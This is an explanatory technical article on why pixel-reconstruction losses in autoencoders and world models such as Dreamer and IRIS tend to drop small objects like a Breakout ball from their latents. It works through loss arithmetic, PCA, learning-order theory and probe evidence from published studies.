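# How pixel-reconstruction losses decide which parts of a scene a latent representation keeps

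## What encoders, latents and reconstruction losses are

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. *Drama* (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network to generate the game's future frames, but the ball was often missing from them.

The network belongs to a large family of models that learn about images by compressing and then redrawing them. Training compares the redrawn image with the original, pixel by pixel, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This requires no labels, which is much of the appeal, but nothing in the comparison marks a ball as more important than an equally large piece of wall. Newer models have this problem too. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists object visibility among the faults of five learned models of Pong, a visually simpler ball game.

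An encoder network turns an image into a short code, called the latent, and a decoder network redraws the image from that code. The latent can be a vector of numbers or a set of discrete symbols. A colour image of 64×64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and the latent is usually far smaller. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers.

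The reconstruction loss is the penalty for differences between the image and the redrawn image. With xᵢ for the original pixel values and x̂ᵢ for the redrawn ones, a common form is the squared error summed over all values:

L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Each term in a pixel-reconstruction loss measures the error in one colour value of one pixel. A task-critical object (one whose state decides whether the task succeeds) therefore affects the loss only through the pixels it covers.

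### Four models that learn by redrawing

A plain autoencoder takes in an image and predicts the same image, and it is trained only on the reconstruction loss. Because the latent is much smaller than the image, the encoder and decoder cannot simply copy the image, and the latent keeps only some of the variation between images.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also takes in an image and predicts it, but its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents, usually a mean and a spread for each dimension, and the decoder works from a random sample of that distribution. The loss is the reconstruction loss plus a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed reference distribution that is the same for every image. A latent whose distribution always matches the reference adds nothing to the KL term but carries no information about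 the image. Encoding a detail therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the KL term.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives an image with most of its patches removed. The encoder processes the remaining patches, the decoder predicts the pixels of the missing ones, and the loss is the squared error on those pixels. The latent is a set of vectors, one for each visible patch, whereas a plain autoencoder's latent is a single short code. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) group MAEs with other models that learn by reconstructing corrupted images.

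A world model is a network that predicts how observations change with an agent's actions. A Dreamer-style world model, named after a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, takes in a sequence of images and the actions between them. At each step it predicts the image, the reward, whether the episode continues, and the next latent. The loss penalises errors in all four predictions, using a KL term for the latent.

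Some models are decoder-free, meaning that no reconstruction loss shapes the latent. Researchers who want pictures to look at can still fit a decoder to the finished latents, or train one alongside the encoder while blocking its error signal from reaching the encoder, as Burchi and Timofte do.

### Why agents work on latents

An agent can use a world model in two ways. In planning, the model predicts the outcomes of many candidate action sequences, and the agent carries out the best one. In policy learning, a second network learns which actions to take by practising on sequences that the world model generates. Both need many predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a planner that tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds of refinement, so the model must predict the outcomes of 9,000 sequences for one plan. Predicting 192 numbers per step takes much less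 computation than predicting a 224×224-pixel image, the size Singh's encoder takes in.

An agent can therefore learn and choose actions using latents instead of images. In DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, the networks that choose and evaluate actions learn entirely from predicted latents. In Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent, the controller is a single linear layer with 867 parameters, and its only inputs are the latent and the state of a memory network that also takes latents as input. When the goal is given as an image, a planner can score an action sequence by the distance between its predicted final latent and the latent of the goal image, called the goal embedding.

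Omissions from the latent therefore limit what a policy can do. If the encoder produces the same latent whether the ball is on the left or the right, any policy that works from that latent alone must treat the two situations alike, however large it is and however long it trains. Memory helps only if an earlier latent contained information about the ball.

The redrawn image, by contrast, usually has no direct effect on the agent. Okada and Taniguchi (2020) point out in *Dreaming* that neither planning nor policy learning uses the decoder once training is over. One exception is IRIS, a world model for Atari games, whose policy acts on redrawn frames, as Wang and colleagues note. If the decoder leaves a ball out of a frame, the agent can't see it there.

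People train with a decoder they won't use later because the reconstruction loss supplies an error signal from every frame, including frames without any reward, and pushes a lot of information into the latent. Opinion on whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the latent is used for. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a robot policy improved more when the world model kept its reconstruction loss, while the decoder-free *LeWorldModel* (2026) had earlier found that planning worked better without one. The later paper suggests that planning benefits from a compact latent and policy learning from a richer one, which is plausible, though neither result establishes it.

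### Missing from the picture, missing from the latent, or present and unused

Okada and Taniguchi named the kind of failure seen in Breakout "object vanishing", meaning that a reconstruction-trained model does not encode or redraw a small object correctly. The term covers two different faults. The object may be missing from the redrawn image, or its state, such as its position, may be impossible to recover from the latent. People often confuse these with a third fault, in which the latent contains the object's state but a given policy or distance makes little use of it.

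An object's absence is easiest to notice in the picture itself. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of physical understanding in video models, gives an example from Cosmos, a video generation model. A ball is still visible in the input clip, but after a few frames Cosmos no longer redraws it properly. The paper suggests that this happens because the ball is small, but calls this explanation speculative.

A latent may contain information about the ball even when the decoded picture doesn't show it. The decoder may be too weak to use that information, or it may be uncertain where the ball is. Under squared error, the best picture is then the average of the possibilities. If the latent narrows a 2×2-pixel ball down to 100 equally likely positions, a pixel in the middle of that region lies under the ball in four of them, so the best picture shows the ball there at 4% of its contrast. A viewer would see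 an empty background. In generated frames, such as those from Breakout, the decoder works from predicted latents, so the ball may also have been lost during prediction.

A decoded picture can also show things that the latent doesn't encode. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) fitted a decoder to the frozen latents of a robot model and found that it sometimes drew a distractor block in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to hallucination by the decoder. A decoder can learn that a scene normally contains a block, or a wall of bricks, and draw one without using any information from the latent.

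One partial check is to use a stronger decoder on the same latent. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) did this by deepening the decoders used with two decoder-free models from 12 to 24 layers. Visible errors remained, and the paper concludes that fine details are "less accessible" in those latents, which is as strong a claim as the result supports. Okada and Taniguchi go further and infer that the latent lacks small objects when the decoder draws them wrongly. They may well be right, since the encoder and decoder train together, but the decoded image alone cannot show that the information is missing from the latent.

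An object is strictly absent from the latent if knowing the latent does not improve any guess about the object's state. The usual test is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the object's known state from frozen latents. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, fitted linear probes to the 256-number latent of a VAE across Atari games. For the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the probes reached an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.18. Always guessing the most common value gave 0.14, an encoder with random, untrained weights gave 0.19, and an encoder trained directly on the known states gave 0.66. So training the VAE did not make these positions easier for a linear probe to predict.

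*LeWorldModel* uses both linear and non-linear probes. A linear probe tests whether information is easy to read off the latent, while a non-linear one tests whether it is there in a more complicated form. A failed probe suggests that the information is absent but doesn't prove it, because a better probe might succeed. A successful probe can also mislead. A good Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so a probe could predict much of the ball's position from the paddle's, even if the latent doesn't encode the ball. Anand and colleagues' figures come from agents that moved at random, which makes this shortcut less likely.

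Singh gives a clear example of information that is present in a latent but unused. The model has no decoder, and the setting is TwoRoom, a toy environment in which an agent has to reach a goal position. A linear probe recovers the agent's position from the latent almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) of 0.99. However, the planner minimises the squared distance between latents, which follows the true distance poorly, with a correlation of 0.43. For faraway goals, moving further away can even reduce this latent distance. The agent's position has too little influence on the distance because it is summed over all 192 dimensions. The result comes from one environment and one training run per model, so it shows that the fault can occur but gives little evidence of how often.

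Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, reports something similar for the part of IRIS that predicts the next frames of Breakout. A linear probe on its internal state recovers much of the ball's horizontal position, with an R² of 0.85. But when Zhang shifted the internal state along the direction the probe associates with the ball, the model's predictions changed about 16 times less than when he shifted it along the paddle's direction. This suggests that the model makes little, but some, use of the ball's position, though Zhang notes that shifting a state along one direction is a coarse test.

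If the encoder has discarded the ball, only a change to the encoder or its training can restore it to the latent. A better decoder improves only the reconstructed image. If the latent contains the ball but the distance measure gives it little weight, the encoder can stay as it is. Singh replaced the distance measure without retraining the encoder or predictor, and the planner reached far more of the distant goals.

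### How much a latent can carry

The simpler of the two common measures of latent capacity is the number of dimensions, which limits how many quantities can vary independently in the latent. A model may stay well below this limit. In Singh's comparison of models with 192-dimensional latents, one model's latents effectively varied along only 18.6 dimensions and another's along 67.8.

The number of dimensions in a latent doesn't determine its precision. In principle, a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole image. In a VAE, noise from the random draw prevents this by blurring the later decimals, so we also need to measure the amount of information, in nats. Singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes ln N nats, and a nat equals about 1.44 bits. A 2×2-pixel ball can occupy 63 × 63 = 3,969 positions in a 64×64 image, so specifying its exact position takes ln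 3,969 ≈ 8.3 nats if all positions are equally likely. Narrowing the ball down to 100 positions, which left it almost invisible in the redrawn image above, takes 3.7 nats.

For a latent made of discrete symbols, the number of possible symbol combinations sets the maximum information it can hold. IRIS describes each 64×64 frame with 16 symbols from a list of 512, which gives at most 16 × ln 512 ≈ 99.8 nats. The ball's position would fit in about a twelfth of that, but the same 16 symbols also have to encode everything else in the frame.

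The KL term of a VAE, averaged over images, is an upper bound on the information that the continuous latent carries about the image. The information in one dimension depends on how widely its values spread across images compared with the noise added to them. If both are Gaussian, the dimension carries about 2.3 nats when the spread is ten times the noise and about 0.35 nats when the two are equal.

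The amount of information in a latent can change even when its size does not. When Burchi and Timofte put more weight on the part of their KL term that acts on the encoder, the latent stayed the same size, but the floor and the agent's shadow sometimes came out as flat surfaces in the reconstructed images. They attribute the flat surfaces to a limit on the information in the latent.

Learning speed is a third limit. A latent with enough dimensions and nats to include the ball can still lack it because training stopped before the encoder learned to include it. Okada and Taniguchi attribute object vanishing largely to this problem, since a small object's error is so weak compared with the rest of the image's that the encoder has trouble learning from it. Longer training may eventually bring in an object that the encoder was slow to learn, but not one that would raise the KL term by more than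 it lowers the reconstruction loss, or one for which larger variations have left no dimension free.

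## How much a small object counts in a pixel loss

The amount by which encoding an object can lower the reconstruction loss follows from the images alone. Suppose the decoder redraws a frame perfectly, except that it paints plain background where an object should be. Every pixel outside the object has zero error. Inside it, each colour value is off by the object's contrast, meaning the difference between the object and the background behind it. For an object that covers n pixels, differs from the background by Δ in all three colour channels and appears in a fraction p of the frames, the omission costs on average

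p × 3n × Δ²

per frame. The cost is therefore proportional to the object's area, to the square of its contrast and to how often it appears.

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) gave an early explanation of why a pixel loss can neglect small objects. Its networks predicted future frames from past frames and the player's actions. They were trained with a squared-error loss and had trouble with small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders. The paper attributes this to the small error signal that a missed bullet produces during training. Consistent with this, a baseline network that did not receive the player's actions failed to predict the object the player controls, yet in every game except Seaquest its squared error was not much worse than that of the full models, because the controlled object occupies only a small part of the image.

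*TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate aerial images, also attributes malformed or missing tiny objects partly to their small share of the training loss.

### The ball example

The examples from here on use a 64×64 colour image, which has 12,288 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The background is dark grey, at 0.15, and the ball is a 2×2 block at 0.95 in all three channels. The ball covers 12 values and differs from the background by 0.8, so leaving it out of the reconstruction adds 12 × 0.8² = 7.68 to the summed squared error.

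Whether 7.68 is a large error depends on what else varies in the images. Suppose the lighting drifts, so that the whole background becomes brighter or darker from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A decoder that always draws the average brightness makes a mean squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 in each value. Over 12,288 values this adds up to 30.7, four times the error from omitting the ball. A drift with a standard deviation of 0.025, about six of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, produces exactly as much error as omitting the ball.

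| What the decoder leaves out | Values affected | Average cost per frame |
|---|---|---|
| The ball | 12 | 7.68 |
| The ball at half the contrast | 12 | 1.92 |
| The ball, if only one frame in ten contains it | 12 | 0.77 |
| A 4×4 ball | 48 | 30.7 |
| Brightness drift with standard deviation 0.025 | 12,288 | 7.68 |
| Brightness drift with standard deviation 0.05 | 12,288 | 30.7 |
| A video background whose values vary with standard deviation 0.2 | 12,288 | 492 |

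In general, a drift adds as much to the loss as the object does when the drift's standard deviation equals Δ√(pf), where f is the fraction of the image that the object covers (here 1/1,024). Raising the resolution doesn't change the ball's relative contribution. At 128×128 pixels the ball would cover 16 pixels instead of 4, but the background would grow by the same factor. Averaging the loss over all values instead of summing it doesn't change the comparison either, although it does matter once the total loss includes a KL term.

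These figures measure only how much the pixel loss increases when the model ignores a feature of the scene. They don't include the latent capacity needed to encode that feature, which also varies a lot. The brightness drift takes one number to describe completely, the ball's position takes two, and a video background may take thousands.

### Why a misplaced ball costs more than a missing one

If a decoder draws the ball in the wrong place, the pixels are wrong both where the ball should be and where the decoder drew it. If the two positions don't overlap, the loss is 15.36, twice the loss from drawing no ball.

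This makes guessing expensive. Suppose the ball is at a certain spot with probability q, and the decoder draws a ball there with a fraction a of its full contrast. As a multiple of 7.68, the cost is (1 − a)² if the guess is right and 1 + a² if it is wrong, so the expected cost is

7.68 × (1 − 2qa + a²).

Drawing the ball at full contrast (a = 1) gives a lower expected loss than leaving the background empty (a = 0) only if q is greater than one half. The expected loss is lowest at a = q, where the ball's contrast equals its probability. If the ball is equally likely to be at any of four separate spots, the best picture shows a ball at a quarter of full contrast in each spot, and its expected loss is still 5.76.

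With more possible positions, the faint balls merge into a smear. In the earlier example, narrowing the ball down to a block of 100 neighbouring positions gave a smear of 4% contrast, which lowers the squared error only from 7.68 to about 7.40. This takes 3.7 of the 8.3 nats needed for the exact position but achieves less than 4% of the possible reduction; the last 4.6 nats achieve the rest. Knowing roughly where the ball is therefore reduces the squared error very little, though it might be quite useful to a player moving a paddle.

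Drawing a small object slightly out of place can increase the loss as much as leaving it out. If the decoder draws the 2×2 ball one pixel too far to the left, two pixels of the real ball are missing and two false ones appear, which again adds 7.68 to the loss. A diagonal shift of one pixel adds 11.52. For a 20×20 block, a sideways shift of one pixel adds only a tenth as much as leaving the block out. *TOGBench* makes the same point about generated images, where a shift of a few pixels is minor for a large object but can move a tiny one off its location entirely.

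*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), which examines lost motion in a robot world model, describes pixel-trained predictors' tendency to produce a blurry average as a long-standing problem. But trained networks don't always do this. In Seaquest, new objects enter at random from the left or the right, and Oh and colleagues' networks drew new objects with reasonable shapes that did not necessarily match the real ones. If the side was truly unpredictable, drawing a fainter object on both sides would have given a lower average loss. The arithmetic describes the picture that minimizes the loss, but a network predicting many steps ahead can fail to produce it.

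### A background that never changes

Papers on this problem often say that reconstruction wastes capacity on the background. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (Racah and Chandar, 2020) says that reconstruction methods spend much of their capacity on unimportant background pixels and miss small or low-contrast objects. *DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) says that Dreamer tends to devote most of its capacity to large, complex patterns, such as backgrounds. This criticism is fair when the background changes but misleading when it is fixed.

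The decoder can store a fixed picture in its own weights. If the latent carried no information at all, the decoder's best option would be to draw the average training image every time, and the expected loss would be the sum of the variances of all values:

L₀ = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

A pixel that has the same value in every frame adds nothing to this sum, no matter how detailed the image is. Encoding information in the latent can only reduce loss that is counted in L₀, so a static brick wall needs no latent capacity. The decoder can store the wall in its weights, which takes some training time.

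The same applies to objects. Leaving a peg out of the latent adds nothing to the loss if the peg always stands in the same place. If the peg is sometimes absent but otherwise always in that place, the average image reduces the loss from omitting it, and the factor p in the omission rule becomes p(1 − p). The average image barely reduces the loss from omitting the moving ball, because the ball covers any given pixel in only about one frame in a thousand.

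A static background still adds a little to the loss, because the decoder never reproduces it exactly. An error of two brightness steps in every value adds up to 0.76, a tenth of the ball's contribution. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) made their autoencoder's loss ignore errors that small, because the many background pixels otherwise outweighed objects such as bullets.

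A small object competes mainly with things that vary over a large area, such as lighting, camera motion or a video playing in the background. Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, add that a reconstruction loss does not distinguish predictable changes over time from unpredictable ones. An unpredictable flicker, which is useless for planning, counts as much as an equally large change that the agent could predict.

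Several groups have compared static and video backgrounds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with scores of up to 1,000. When Deng and colleagues replaced the static background with videos of driving cars, Dreamer's score fell from 840 to 30 on Cheetah Run, from 721 to 82 on Reacher Easy and from 967 to 88 on Cup Catch, where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup. Dreamer's high score on Cup Catch with the static background suggests that it can keep track of a fairly small object when the background doesn't change.

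The drop may be partly due to unfamiliar backgrounds, because Deng and colleagues used different videos for training and evaluation. They also raised the weight of the reward loss to 1,000 in the video setting, which should have helped Dreamer if it affected the comparison at all. Most of these tasks involve fairly large bodies, so the scores are better evidence about the background than about small objects.

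Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, used bouncing coloured balls as an intermediate background between a static one and natural video. Dreamer matched two decoder-free methods on the static background, scored much lower than the better of them on Cheetah Run with the balls, and made little progress on any of the three tasks with natural video. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) reports a similar pattern for SLAC, which also learns by reconstruction. SLAC generally did best on static backgrounds, while simple moving distractors lowered the performance of the methods other than the paper's own.

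This fits the variance argument, but Li's second decoder-free method, which predicts the latents of future frames, complicates it. With the bouncing balls, that method did worse than Dreamer and barely improved on any of the three tasks. Large moving distractions can evidently keep an agent from learning even when it is trained without a pixel loss. Li ran only three random seeds per task on an older architecture, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

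Small objects can also be lost when the background is static. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) tried a VAE-style reconstruction loss on Atari games, where much of the screen often stays the same. The reconstructed frames left out the foreground completely, and most of the latents converged to a single point. A decoder that receives nearly the same latent for every frame can draw little more than an average picture. The reconstruction loss alone does not explain why the objects seem to have been lost even without a large moving background.

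### Changing the size of the target

Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) tested the role of area most directly, in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*. They trained Dreamer on two tasks in which the target's position changed at random every episode. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to bring its tip to the target, and in the other task, a robot has to move a cube to a target on a table. Dreamer learned from a fixed dataset of one million steps, with 250,000 training updates, and an attempt succeeded if the tip or cube ended within 5 cm of the target.

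In the first comparison, the target was either a visible marker in the image or only a set of coordinates, which the world model had to reconstruct alongside the image. The agents struggled with only coordinates and did much better with the marker. They also succeeded more often where the model reconstructed the target's position more accurately. Ferraro and colleagues attribute the gap to how many values the target adds to the loss. Coordinates add at most three, while a marker adds three for every pixel it covers.

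They then trained Dreamer on Reacher with markers of different sizes. Below a diameter of about 5 pixels, the model had difficulty predicting the target's position, and the policy had difficulty learning to reach it. A disc of that diameter covers about 20 pixels, or 60 colour values. With a single-pixel marker, which contributes three values, performance was as low as with coordinates alone.

Shrinking a marker reduces its share of the loss, but it may also make the marker harder for the encoder to detect. *TOGBench* describes a related difficulty in image generators, where an object less than about 8 pixels across can be smaller than one cell of the latent grid and so shares that cell with its surroundings. A third experiment by Ferraro and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They multiplied the target's part of the loss by different coefficients on Reacher and the cube task.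 Very high coefficients improved the reconstruction of the target and allowed the agent to learn the task.

That is good evidence that the balance of the loss caused the problem. However, the paper says the decoder's separate outputs were reweighted, which suggests that the change applied to the coordinates and not to the marker's pixels. If so, it is unclear whether weighting those pixels more heavily would have preserved a marker of two or three pixels. The best coefficient may also differ between environments, and Ferraro and colleagues looked for a solution that needs less tuning.

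Their simplest solution was to give the policy the target's coordinates as well as the latent. They scored it on four tasks without visible markers, with three training runs each. A score of 1 means the object ended exactly on the target, and an object left at the coordinate origin, roughly where it starts, would score about 0.37. Ordinary Dreamer averaged 0.32, no better than leaving the object there. With the coordinates, the average rose to 0.60, and the score on Reacher rose from 0.27 to 0.80. The policy could evidently use the target's position when given it, so the latent had probably been limiting its performance. The new version also calculated its reward from the distance to the target instead of learning to predict it, which may account for some of the gain.

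Counting values is a rougher explanation than the area-times-contrast rule, because squared error also depends on how much each value varies. Three coordinates in metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, would add only 0.03 to a plain squared-error loss if the model ignored them, compared with 7.68 for the ball. The same coordinates in centimetres would add far more. The similar results for coordinates and a single-pixel marker therefore don't show that the two had equal weight in the loss, since both may have had too little.

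The size experiment supports the rule's claim about area, but Ferraro and colleagues did not report varying the marker's contrast or how often it appeared. If the rule is right, a marker with half the contrast should need four times the area, or twice the diameter, to have the same effect on the loss. The 5-pixel threshold also comes from one task with a fixed amount of training. Reacher's standard background is static, so the marker was competing mainly with the moving arm, and with longer training the model might have learned to reconstruct smaller markers once it could reconstruct the arm well.

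## Which image variations an autoencoder learns first

A small latent has few dimensions, so what it keeps depends on how much error each dimension can remove, as well as on the total error from leaving something out. Leaving out the ball adds a quarter as much error as ignoring a brightness drift with a standard deviation of 0.05. But in an autoencoder with only linear layers, a latent dimension that encodes the brightness removes about 4,000 times as much error as one that encodes the ball. Nonlinear networks can in principle close most of this gap, but they also tend to learn the large variations first.

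### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns of change that account for most of the variation in a dataset. In images, one pattern might be that all pixels get brighter together, and another that the left half gets brighter while the right half gets darker. Each pattern is a direction in the space of all possible images, which has 12,288 dimensions for a 64×64 colour image. PCA subtracts the average image and finds the direction along which the images vary most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along the k-th component is λₖ, and these variances add up to L₀, the loss of a decoder that always outputs the average image.

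Now suppose the encoder records only how far each image lies along K of these directions, and the decoder redraws the image from those K numbers. The remaining error is the variance along all the other directions, so the error is smallest when the encoder records the K directions with the largest variance:

L_K = L₀ − (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)

A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder each only multiply their input by a matrix, has the same optimum. Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that its squared error has essentially one minimum, at which it reconstructs each image from the K largest components. (The latent can hold any reversible mixture of the K numbers, so a single latent dimension need not match a single component.) Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where the network uses the wrong components or too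 few of them and some small change to its weights would reduce the error.

Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum is also a global minimum in linear networks of any depth. So if a linear autoencoder omits an object that varies, either it has too few latent dimensions or its training hasn't finished, perhaps because it has slowed near a saddle point.

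### The ball's many small directions

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the ball occupy one of 1,024 non-overlapping positions, the cells of a 32×32 grid, all equally likely. By symmetry, its variance of about 7.68 splits evenly among 1,023 directions, each with a variance of

7.68 / 1,024 = 0.0075

The missing direction is the one in which all the cells brighten together. The ball causes no variance in that direction because it adds the same total brightness wherever it is. The brightness drift lies entirely in that direction and has a variance of 30.7, which is 4,096 times the variance in any one of the ball's directions. A drift with a standard deviation of only 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, would have as much variance as one of the ball's directions.

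A linear autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions, as many as in Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing model, would use one for the brightness and 31 for the ball. Those 31 capture 0.23 of the ball's total variance of 7.67, or 3%, and the reconstructed ball has on average about 3% of its true contrast. Reconstructing the ball at full contrast takes all 1,023 directions. Letting the ball occupy any of 3,969 overlapping positions doesn't help, because no direction then has a variance above 0.0078.

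For an object of n pixels that can appear anywhere in an image of P pixels, the variance per direction is about

3n²Δ² / P

The area counts twice here, because a larger object both causes more error and has fewer separate positions to occupy. Doubling the ball's width therefore multiplies the variance per direction by 16:

| What varies | Cost of leaving it out | Number of directions | Variance per direction |
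|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a 2×2 ball | 7.68 | 1,023 | 0.0075 |
| Position of a 4×4 ball | 30.7 | 255 | 0.12 |
| Position of an 8×8 block | 123 | 63 | 1.92 |
| Position of a 16×16 block | 492 | 15 | 30.7 |
| Brightness, with standard deviation 0.05 | 30.7 | 1 | 30.7 |

Omitting the 4×4 ball adds the same reconstruction error as omitting the brightness drift, but a linear autoencoder encodes the drift long before it finishes encoding the ball. Objects with fewer possible positions are also easier to encode. The variance of a 2×2 peg that always stands in one of four holes splits into only three directions of 1.92 each, so the peg is far easier to encode than a ball that can be anywhere.

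Despite the poor picture, a precise enough probe could in principle find the ball from a single latent dimension, because a randomly chosen ball direction gives a different number for each of the 1,024 positions. But these numbers have a standard deviation of only 0.087, compared with 5.5 for the brightness, so a little noise in the latent would make many of the positions indistinguishable.

### What a nonlinear decoder changes

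A nonlinear decoder can draw a sharp ball in the right place from just two numbers that specify its position. This removes all 7.67 of the ball's error, or about 3.8 per latent dimension. Encoding brightness still removes more error per dimension, but by a factor of 8 instead of 4,096, and three latent dimensions can describe the entire scene. According to the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026), sufficiently expressive networks could compress data of any dimension into a single number. If such a network leaves out the ball, a shortage of latent dimensions is a weak explanation.

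An autoencoder needs a nonlinear decoder to get its reconstruction error below the PCA limit. A linear decoder can only add up K fixed images in different amounts, however powerful the encoder is. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (Refinetti and Goldt, 2022) studies networks with one nonlinear hidden layer followed by a linear decoder, so the limit applies to them too. The decoders in Dreamer-style world models have several nonlinear layers and can get below this limit.

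Reconstruction error alone doesn't determine what a nonlinear autoencoder encodes. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with two hidden factors. One factor adds variance along one direction. The other depends on the first but is uncorrelated with it and adds no variance, so PCA cannot detect it. An autoencoder with a single hidden unit and a suitable nonlinearity picked up both, even though its reconstruction loss was higher than a linear autoencoder's.

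A small ball might enter a latent in a similar way if its position depended on something larger, such as the paddle. The method would not help with a ball that moves independently of everything else in the scene. Conde Mendes and colleagues note that when the two factors are independent, finding the hidden one takes far more data and computation.

### Why training starts with the large variations

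A network that could represent the ball still has to learn to do so. Refinetti and Goldt derived equations for how their autoencoders change during training. In these equations, the speed of learning a component is roughly proportional to its variance, so the network learns the largest components first. The loss stays nearly level, drops suddenly when the network learns another component, and levels off again. The equations also predicted the loss accurately on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

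If the same proportionality held exactly in the ball example, a network that learned the brightness in 100 updates would need about 410,000 to learn one of the ball's directions. By comparison, Ferraro and colleagues trained Dreamer for 250,000 updates in their marker experiments. Dreamer isn't a linear model, however, and common training methods adjust the step size for each weight, which may reduce the difference.

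Baldi pointed out in a related conference paper that saddle points with lower error are harder to leave, because fewer directions lead down from them. This may also make later components slow to learn, since a linear network that has already learned the lighting and the large objects has fewer ways to reduce its error than it had at the start.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, learn in a similar order. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), the time needed to learn a direction is proportional to a negative power of its variance, so the model learns overall structure much sooner than fine detail. Experiments with deep, fully connected networks confirmed this. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites work in which a two-layer nonlinear network also learned the statistics of its data one after another.

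Deep autoencoders also follow this order. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) measured reconstructed images along the principal components of the originals at different stages of training. They found that both convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned the large components first and the small ones exponentially more slowly.

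Balestriero and LeCun also offer a theorem to explain why a linear analysis works for deep networks. According to the theorem, if the encoder is powerful enough, the linear and nonlinear problems are equivalent at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training for a linear one. However, the proof covers only a linear decoder and assumes that the encoder can produce any latent. The evidence for the claim about deep decoders is therefore mainly experimental.

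The earlier ball example suggests another reason a nonlinear decoder doesn't find the two-number solution right away. Halving the encoder's typical error in brightness removes 75% of the squared error from the drift. Narrowing the ball's position down to 100 possibilities removes less than 4% of the squared error from the ball, so the training signal for improving rough coordinates is weak until they are almost exact. The decoder must also learn how the coordinates map to pixels, which it can do only once the encoder supplies them.

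Convolutional networks may avoid part of this problem. They apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter that detects the ball in one place detects it anywhere, and every frame helps to train it. According to the 2025 theory of diffusion models, convolutional networks learned small patches quickly and did not follow the fully connected networks' order. But those networks didn't have to pass the image through a short latent. An encoder must record where the ball is as well as detect it. Balestriero and LeCun's convolutional autoencoder still learned the large components first, so shared filters probably don't remove the difficulty completely.

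### When redrawing and recognising need different features

The order of learning matters only if the task depends on the variations that come late. To measure this, Balestriero and LeCun analysed a linear encoder whose latent feeds both a decoder and a classifier. The training loss is the classification error plus a weight times the reconstruction error. They derived the best encoder for every weight. When the weight is very small, this encoder is the ordinary least-squares classifier, and when it is very large, the encoder is PCA.

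Their alignment theorem states when the weight makes no difference. This is the case only if the K main ways in which the images differ from one another in their pixels are also the K main ways in which they differ in their labels. Since real datasets never quite satisfy this condition, they also define a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

alignment(K) = ‖YᵀY V_K‖² / ‖YᵀY V‖²

Here Y contains the labels of all the images. V contains the images' coordinates along every principal component, scaled to equal size, and V_K contains only the coordinates along the K largest components. The squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. An alignment of 1 means that the K largest components contain all the label information that a linear classifier could use.

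Across seven datasets, alignment between the two tasks fell as images became more complicated. For images without backgrounds, the tasks were closely aligned even when the latent had only 20% as many dimensions as the image. Alignment was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but fewer classes. On TinyImageNet, which has small but varied photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the latent and was complete only when the latent was as large as the image.

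They then tested the same idea with nonlinear classifiers. Before training, they filtered all the TinyImageNet images to keep only some of the principal components. A classifier given only the largest components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. One given only the smallest, which explain about 20%, reached 55%. The small components generally gave better results on the datasets with backgrounds.

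This result is easy to overstate. The top 90% and bottom 20% of the variance overlap, so the two filtered sets had some components in common. The variance of natural images falls steeply from one component to the next, so a few large components can explain 90% of it, while the bottom 20% is spread across nearly all the others. The small components are more useful together, but a single small component isn't necessarily more useful than a large one. The classifiers also used filtered images, so the experiment did not measure what an autoencoder's latent contains.

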